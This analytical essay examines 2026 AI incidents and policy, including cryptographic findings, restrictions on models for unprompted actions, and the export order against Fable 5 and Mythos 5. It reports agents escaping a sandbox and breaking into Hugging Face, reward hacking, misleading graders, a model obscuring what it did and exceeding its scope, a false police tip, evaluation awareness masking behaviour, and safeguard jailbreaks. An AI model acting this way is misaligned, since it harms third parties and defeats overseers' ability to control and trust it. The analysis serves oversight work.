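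Anthropic had already dealt with an easier case in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that Mythos Preview had helped find on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. ITWeb reports that the attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million (roughly 2²⁶). HAWK's developers withdrew it from the American standards process the next day. No system in use was affected, so publishing the attack did little harm, and it kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard. In a passage posted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, since the world was choosing replacements for its old ones.

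On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, on the lattice problems that underlie two of the new post-quantum standards. One contained a quantum algorithm that is faster than earlier methods for enormous keys but far slower for keys of the size people use. Before publication, Anthropic had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government, and rumours of a catastrophic break had spread. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the critic Elliot Glazer blames the secrecy for "unnecessary panic". Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, would have preferred everyone to wait patiently for the disclosure.

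On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They described no immediate threat, and the post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided to keep their methods secret. Both now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

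By then The New York Times had reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request that the companies do such work only in small, defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, though he too saw no immediate danger.

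The NSA did not immediately respond to questions from the news agency AFP, but there is a good case for its request. Replacing the cryptography in every bank, phone and power station takes years, so the usual 90 days would be far too short. A spy can also record encrypted messages today and read them once a method leaks, so switching to new standards later won't protect those messages. Each additional researcher who knows the method adds to the risk that it is leaked or stolen.

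Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, argued that week that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies cited her in their statement, which AFP took as a sign that they were continuing. Two rivals found weaknesses separately within months, which is some evidence that she is right.

Her argument is stronger against pausing the research than against temporarily keeping its results secret. If the companies stop looking for weaknesses, defenders may first learn of one when somebody uses it against them. Continuing the research but delaying publication at least lets defenders know that they have to act. Either policy is compatible with letting only a few people know the method.

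The NSA has a conflict of interest in judging this, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them and could want to keep a weakness for its own use. But its public conduct suggests it wants these weaknesses fixed. On 2 December it joined other American agencies in urging everyone to move faster to the post-quantum standards, which would fix them.

Secrecy also leaves outsiders unable to judge how urgent the migration is. After Anthropic's November papers, a group of more than 20 cryptographers urged AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. This would be useful because a system that survives a determined attack deserves more trust. But readers could also use a list of the systems that survived to guess which ones didn't, so the laboratories may have to withhold even some of their failed attacks until the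 migration is further along.

The two companies are meanwhile tightening safeguards to stop customers from using their models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Anthropic had listed testing common encryption protocols for research as low-risk dual use, and it may have to change that classification. Academic cryptographers would then lose help with work that makes everyone safer. The existing access programmes don't suit them well. Daybreak's rules, for example, are hard to apply to a public encryption standard because members may test only what they own or have permission to test, and nobody owns the mathematics behind the standard.

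## Restricting a model for what it might do unprompted

Vetting customers does little to prevent the harm a model causes while working for an honest customer. The case for restricting such a model rests on three claims: the model sometimes acts outside its authority, it can do serious harm when it does, and oversight may not catch this in time. If all three are true, the developer or a government should limit who can use the model, limit what it can access, or keep it from running at all.

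The first claim concerns a model's propensity, meaning how often it does something rather than whether it can. A model can overstep even if no user is malicious and no customer has access to it. Internal use can therefore be unsafe too, since the model runs programs on the developer's computers during training and attacks a target during a cyber test. OpenAI accepted this in September 2026, when it required safeguards against Astra's own unauthorised actions during internal development as well as after release.

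A model can behave better than its predecessors and still be more dangerous. In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released. But it was also far more capable than earlier models, which made it better at working around restrictions, and people were giving it more autonomy. If a new model oversteps half as often per task as the old one but gets four times as many tasks, incidents double, and each one may do more damage.

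### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model never intended for release, which it had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. OpenAI prompted the models to pursue advanced attacks on their assigned targets. To find the upper limit of their abilities, it reduced their refusals and left off the usual classifiers. It gave them no direct internet access, only a service that supplied software packages.

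On 8 July, agents running on these models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems, using login details that were already public and flaws in Hugging Face's own software. They ran code on 41 server workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and got into four accounts on other services. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test.

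OpenAI acknowledged in a later technical report that its staff had several chances to stop this. In May, agents in training had begun leaving one another notes in the package service. On 27 June, responders traced an alert from a monitoring tool to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after the service had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline and made repairs, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet the next day. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own models until 20 July, a week after it had ended.

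This is strong evidence for the claim about oversight. Some alarms worked, but the people who answered them didn't recognise how serious the situation was. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and a new attack would be harder to catch.

OpenAI's explanation is "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". Some tasks appeared impossible, the models rarely gave up, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned work. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes.

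Training also contributed to the agents' attack on Hugging Face, because it had already rewarded less ambitious versions of the same behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another agent had to make a post on a test social media site show a particular time, but its interface had no way of setting one, so the agent took full control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

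### Claude on real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's assessment, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, which is standard for such tests. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

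Anthropic at first emphasised the misconfiguration. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the models' internet access in the first three incidents to an error in an outside company's test environment. In its September assessment, the company judged the behaviour itself misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that this contradicts the July explanation. The two accounts can both be true, however, since the misconfiguration let Claude reach real systems and recklessness explains why it continued.

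Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could give it confidential information.

In a separate case, AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cyber test. This case involved no configuration error, because AISI had given the model internet access on purpose. As in the other cases, the model ran without its cyber safeguards.

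Later cases went beyond hacking tests. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Fortune and The Business Times reported that in one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site's staff marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

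The false tip took no unusual ability, so a model well behind the frontier can also overstep. But it did little harm, and a single false tip would hardly justify withdrawing a model. Justifying a severe restriction would take an incident closer to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Configuration errors or misalignment

Many security specialists would treat these incidents mainly as failures of isolation. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons of the Hugging Face incident are old ones, such as isolating anything that runs code and keeping track of login credentials. On this view, the attacker used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy.

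This argument has considerable merit. The testers had told the models to carry out attacks and had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop them. Anthropic's models had also been told that nothing around them was real. A human penetration tester given the same briefing would have a decent excuse for attacking a real company if their employer had accidentally connected the exercise to it.

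OpenAI also has evidence that its customers get a much safer product than the one in the test. In preliminary experiments, a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym less than a hundredth as often when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

But poor isolation only explains why a model was able to reach a real system. At Hugging Face it doesn't even fully explain that, because nobody had left the agents connected by mistake. They spent a lot of computing power breaking out. Nor does it explain the training exercises, in which agents took control of machines to finish trivial tasks, or the models' attempts to mislead the automated graders about how they had got their answers. (OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers.)

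Both companies also used the word "misaligned" about their own models, an embarrassing admission for companies that sell agents. They could have blamed only the network.

Misalignment is therefore the better explanation for why the models acted as they did, and poor isolation for why they could. This doesn't mean the models were trying to hurt anyone. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test, though this made little practical difference to the company they broke into.

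The explanation affects which restriction makes sense. If the problem were only a badly configured network, the developer could fix the network and release the model on schedule. But a tendency to work around obstacles stays with the model wherever it is deployed, including in a customer's systems, where the developer doesn't control the network. That is a reason to delay release until the developer has retrained the model or shown that other safeguards contain the tendency.

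### Pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI's first restrictions applied to models that the public could not use. By 23 July it had shut down the workloads running the family of research models behind the incident and locked away the models' weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. The two-week pause it announced in August also covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had not been involved in the incident.

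OpenAI held back some larger runs for longer. On 28 August it restarted the big training run it had paused, after adding new security requirements, but it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs in September. It also began requiring a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. Anthropic had already introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

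A new rule at OpenAI addresses the mistake of 27 June. If staff receive a severe alert and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Despite these measures, another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions in late September. The company stopped that training run and temporarily halted training, evaluation and other tool-using work with its most capable models, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports.

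OpenAI cancelled a release at about the same time. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had decided against it. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet" the company's standard for safety and alignment. She gave two reasons:

- **Deception.** The model was less reliable than GPT-6 Astra in explaining what it had done. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* describes it as obscuring its actions and implying that it had or had not completed certain tasks.
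- **Exceeding its scope.** The model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, and used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

The two failings are worse together, because a user who gets a false account of what an agent did may not discover that it overstepped. Neither involves criminals or foreign states, so this restriction is about as purely safety-based as any so far. GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks. Jain told the Journal that it is hard to train an agent to push through obstacles without also training it to ignore limits.

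Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants model development to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A higher standard for release makes sense for misuse, since outsiders are more likely than employees to be malicious, but it makes less sense for misalignment, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion never had an outside user. Cancelling a release means fewer people run the model, but it doesn't change what the model might do in the company's own tests. OpenAI planned to keep working on the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

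Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, is not convinced by suggestions that OpenAI's decision was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models and the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but calls it negligent to leave such decisions to any private company. Jackson also complains that the company apparently took weeks to tell officials after its agents got into Australian government medical data. A regulator that learns of incidents that late has little chance of stopping a release because of them.

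Anthropic's main restriction was to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. This is an easy way to prevent a repeat of most of its incidents, but it makes some tests less like real work, where agents usually have internet access.

Checking customers' identities is the usual answer to misuse, but it helps with unprompted behavior only by reducing how often the model runs. Limiting what an agent can access and requiring it to ask before taking risky steps address the problem more directly. How long an agent works may also matter. In the ExploitGym runs, OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to probe its environment and join the other agents' message board.

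### Tests of conduct

Developers test whether a model behaves well enough to release by giving it chances to misbehave. OpenAI built one such test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks. It placed tempting targets, called honeypots, in a simulated version of the test environment and checked whether a model attacked them instead of doing its assigned task. The models ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

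In another test, OpenAI denied a model permission for an action and watched what it did next. The model could stop or look for a safer alternative, but it failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a weakness to bypass the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the refusal. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and counted how often each model's behaviour was flagged for more serious misalignment.

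Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox to test whether Claude would use credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported the results in November, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

| Test | Earlier models | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to attack a honeypot | GPT-5.6 Sol: 56% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| More serious flags in simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra: about half as many |
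| Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5: 39%; Opus 5.5: 3.3% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

The honeypot test's one real strength is that it detects the behaviour that caused the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, did badly on the test. Claude's big improvement on the test came between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, and the difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is too small to mean much.

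A result of zero is also weaker evidence when there are fewer trials. If a model makes no attempt in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 trials without an attempt, for example, the rate could still be 1%, which would mean about 100 attempts in 10,000 similar tasks. Few customers, however, will give the model tasks as frustrating as the hardest ones in ExploitGym.

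More seriously, OpenAI designed the honeypots around a failure it already knew about. On 28 September, AISI published results from a different set of simulations, in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson reports that Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, argued from fake accounts against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. Astra did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's test but worse on AISI's, so a developer that had seen only OpenAI's result would have been too confident.

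### When a model suspects a test

Astra often appeared to be aware that it was in a simulation when AISI tested it. Models increasingly mention this possibility in their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases when AISI tested it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and warned that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

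A driver who spots a police car slows down, so a speed check next to the car says little about how fast people usually drive. A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test creates the same difficulty. Suppose it suspects a test in a share s of trials. If it oversteps at rate a when suspicious and at rate b when not, then

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of trials (s = 0.96), never oversteps in those (a = 0), and oversteps in half of the rest (b = 0.5). The measured rate is then 2%, so the model would look almost perfectly behaved even if it overstepped half the time in real work. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, and a model may mention the possibility of a test without acting any differently. But a low score alone can't rule this out when the model suspects a test in nearly all the trials.

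A model that suspects it is being tested might also attack a simulated company because it thinks no real company is involved. Its defenders can then argue that the test exaggerates the danger. AISI's Robert Kirk, who leads the team that ran the simulations with Astra, was not reassured. He said that the model's reasoning was uncertain and that "it still attacks, including targets it stated were real".

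Anthropic's incidents are a better reason to doubt that defence. Claude's instructions wrongly described its environment as a simulation, and it harmed real systems as a result. An agent that causes harm whenever it mistakes the real world for a test is unsafe to connect to the real world, however well it behaves otherwise.

Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic, as OpenAI partly did by basing a simulation on its employees' ordinary coding tasks. Testers can also compare trials in which the model mentions being tested with trials in which it doesn't. This comparison misses any suspicion the model doesn't express, and models' reasoning has generally become harder to monitor.

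A bad result on a conduct test is therefore better evidence than a good one. If a model attacks things it has no permission to attack, the developer has a reason to restrict it even if the model thought it was being tested. A model that behaves perfectly might be well aligned or might have recognised the test, and the developer needs other evidence to tell which. Records of what a model does in actual use would help most. OpenAI is now collecting such records by monitoring all of Astra's tool-using work for customers, but outsiders can learn from them only if the company publishes how often the monitor intervenes and why.

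## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time. The Commerce Department gave no reason in its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials later offered several, some anonymously. Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in downplaying the danger.

### From release to shutdown

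Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The events leading to the order began when researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every frontier model, including those from other laboratories. At least five other companies called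 officials that evening and the next morning.

On Friday, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the models. The Anthropic source says that on a 1 p.m. call, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take them down because of a "national security threat", without further details. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not agree to remove the models. The Politico story *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision".

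At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to apply for a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had cut off everyone's access to both models.

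### Why a rule about foreigners ended all access

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by cutting off Americans too.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew this and used export law to get a complete shutdown. The timing supports that reading, since officials had asked for a complete shutdown a few hours earlier.

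Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

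The letter cited a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited § 744.22, a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a foreign military's intelligence service, as Cyber Security News describes. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the use of § 744.22 odd. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered people from every country. The letter also did not explain what a military intelligence service might do with the models.

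The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as exporting it to their home country. A Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office would therefore have needed a licence to use Fable 5 at work, unless she was a US permanent resident.

Whether using a hosted model counts as an export is disputed. The weights stay with the developer, and the customer sees only the model's answers. *Harvard Law Review* argues that BIS has traditionally understood "release" as revealing the technology itself, such as a program's source code, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that customers can use the answers to distil a copy of the model. But the regulations exclude the machine-readable version of an ordinary program from the deemed-export rule, even though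 people can, with effort, reverse-engineer it.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might qualify. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, so the legal argument depends on how bad the jailbreak was. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

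A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon has not published its report, but Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report.

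According to Moussouris, the researchers tested the models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their first request, but they found a way to get similar help. Moussouris thinks they were doing ordinary defensive work and had not really bypassed anything. She is well qualified to judge, though she saw the report at Anthropic's invitation and signed the open letter against the order.

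Anthropic agrees that the technique got Fable 5 to identify several flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Security teams use such demonstrations, called proofs of concept, to understand a flaw and check that a fix works, but attackers can also build on them. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that these demonstrations were the main worry (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, mentioned only the discovery of known, minor flaws. The company described the exploit code on 30 June.

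Anthropic's main evidence is that weaker models could do the same things. In the company's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

If that is right, an attacker gained nothing from getting these particular answers out of Fable 5. But the technique might also have worked on harder flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Known and planted flaws are useful for checking whether safeguards hold, but they show little about the most a jailbreak could unlock. Anthropic, which was judging its own product, reports that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models.

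### What officials said

Officials described a much more serious problem. A White House official told Politico that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

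These accounts and Anthropic's cannot all be right. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If one of the other five companies had found a way to unlock the model's full abilities, the government had a far stronger case than it would have from Amazon's report alone. But neither those companies' findings nor the NSA's assessment is public.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, made the clearest on-the-record statement about the order a month later, when he testified to a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that BIS had acted on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI, the department's testing centre, was responsible for assessing models. He did not give the committee the evaluation's findings.

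Kessler's claim has some support, because the government was uneasy about Mythos before Amazon called. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved it. The company then added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Other reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this kind of access a couple of weeks before the order.

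A source close to Anthropic says that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter who said suspicions about a China-linked group were part of the reason for the order. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised Chinese access in the conversations about the jailbreak.

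### The case for acting on 12 June

An official making the decision that Friday knew that Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous to release to the public without strong safeguards. A major investor in Anthropic, which had a financial reason to keep quiet, was reporting that those safeguards could fail. After the NSA looked at the findings, officials thought they had proof.

The government also had little time, because Fable 5 was already on public sale and somebody less scrupulous than Amazon might find the same weakness within days. An administration official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. The company could restore a suspended model later, but nobody could undo a successful attack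 on a bank or a weapons laboratory. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, sets out this reasoning for stopping the export before settling the technical merits.

Officials also say they tried persuasion first. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

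Anthropic's stated position partly supported the government's action. Earlier that month, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks in one of four areas. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that cybersecurity was one of those areas and that Amazon was a third party. But Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, which a 90-minute ultimatum doesn't provide.

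The charge of non-cooperation is hard to judge. A source close to the company says Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details to act on. The two sides also disagree about whether officials could reach Amodei. But officials did ask Anthropic to take the models down, and it did not do so until the order came. Asking for evidence first was reasonable when so many customers depended on the product. Still, Anthropic had spent two months publicly warning how dangerous this class of model was, and it could have switched Fable 5 off for a weekend while its engineers looked into the report.

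All this makes a good case for a short pause, but a weaker one for keeping Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks. Checking whether other models could produce the same results should take days at most. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks were at an impasse by the next day. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently build.

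### The order against each justification

A **capability-based** reason would have needed evidence that Fable 5's safeguards could not contain its most dangerous abilities. Nobody disputed those abilities, and an official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. But if ability alone was the problem, the government should have objected before 9 June, when it already knew the launch was coming. The models were also just as capable on 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls. A jailbreak that reached Fable 5's full abilities could have justified the order. Officials said they had one, but the public evidence doesn't show it.

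A **misuse-based** reason would have needed proof that the jailbreak gave attackers help they could not get elsewhere. According to Anthropic's results, the jailbreak added no capability, which would put it at the bottom of the severity scale the company later drafted. To refute that result, the government would have had to show the jailbreak working on a flaw that GPT-5.5 and the other models could not find. The NSA could easily have run this test, and officials could have announced the outcome without describing the technique.

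The official who wanted the model locked down until government systems were ready made the dual-use argument that defenders needed a head start. A head start would have required letting defenders keep their access, but the order also cut off the Glasswing partners.

No official publicly gave a **safety** reason in the strict sense, which is that the models might do harm without anyone intending it. Sacks used the word "safety", but he was talking about a jailbreak. A safety reason would have needed evidence of the models acting without authority. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had disclosed some by the end of the summer, when they described what Mythos 5 had done on the live internet during cyber tests, but Commerce had already withdrawn the order.

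The national security concern that the models might reach China's military or intelligence services is narrower than any of these justifications and fits the order's wording best. It would explain why Lutnick cited § 744.22 and why he included Mythos 5. Doubts about a vetted partner would be a good reason to restrict that model, whereas a jailbreak is a poor one because vetted partners already use it with few safeguards. The government would have needed evidence about who had access and what they had done with it. Even then, the obvious remedy was to cut off the suspect organisation without affecting unrelated users such as a hospital in Toronto.

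### Would the same standard halt every release?

Anthropic's most quoted objection was that requiring every developer to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

The argument is valid against a standard under which one narrow jailbreak makes a deployment unsafe. Every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to such jailbreaks, so that standard would classify every developer's deployments as unsafe. Anthropic could also point out that other models on sale gave the same answers without any jailbreak. A rule that removed Fable 5 for those answers but left GPT-5.5 on sale would punish the developer with the stricter filters.

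But the government may have been applying a different standard. Its officials spoke of a bar that only Mythos had passed, so perhaps the rule was that a jailbreak is grounds for recall when the model behind the safeguards is that capable. In June this rule would have affected only Anthropic, but it would have stopped other companies' new releases as they caught up, which OpenAI was about to do. The complaints about Anthropic's attitude suggest another possible standard, that a company may keep its model on sale as long as it pauses when asked. That standard wouldn't halt any company that complied, though it depends on officials having good reasons for asking.

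The government later let Fable 5 return, although Anthropic said openly that people would find more jailbreaks. This is evidence against the strictest reading of the order. Anthropic's criticism of that rule was correct, but the government probably never meant to apply it to everyone. Anthropic could hardly have known this, since the letter stated no standard.

### The terms of the return

Mythos 5 came back first. In a letter of 26 June, which Bloomberg described in Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could release the model to "certain trusted partners" listed in an annex. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the letter as also covering those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. This was a much better way to separate defenders from possible attackers, because somebody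 had considered each organisation and access no longer depended on nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. In export law, diversion means an item reaching someone who was not supposed to have it.

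By then Anthropic had its new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report almost every time. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong about the fix but partly right about the harm to defenders, since the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the *old* safeguards, it is hard to see why its parent department had ordered the model's suspension. CAISI might have reached that view only after two weeks of testing, which nobody had time for on 12 June. The description is also Anthropic's, and CAISI's own written results would be a fair test of it.

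According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and deal with security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. The company said it would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help test them. It promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to set aside computing power for government research, and said it would work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry.

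These commitments are useful, and the first could prevent a repeat, because officials who have tested the safeguards themselves will be harder to alarm with a single report. But "should circumstances change" is a very loose condition for taking a product off the market. It gives Anthropic a strong reason to agree to the next official request, whether or not the request is a good one.

### Executive Order 14409 and the threat behind it

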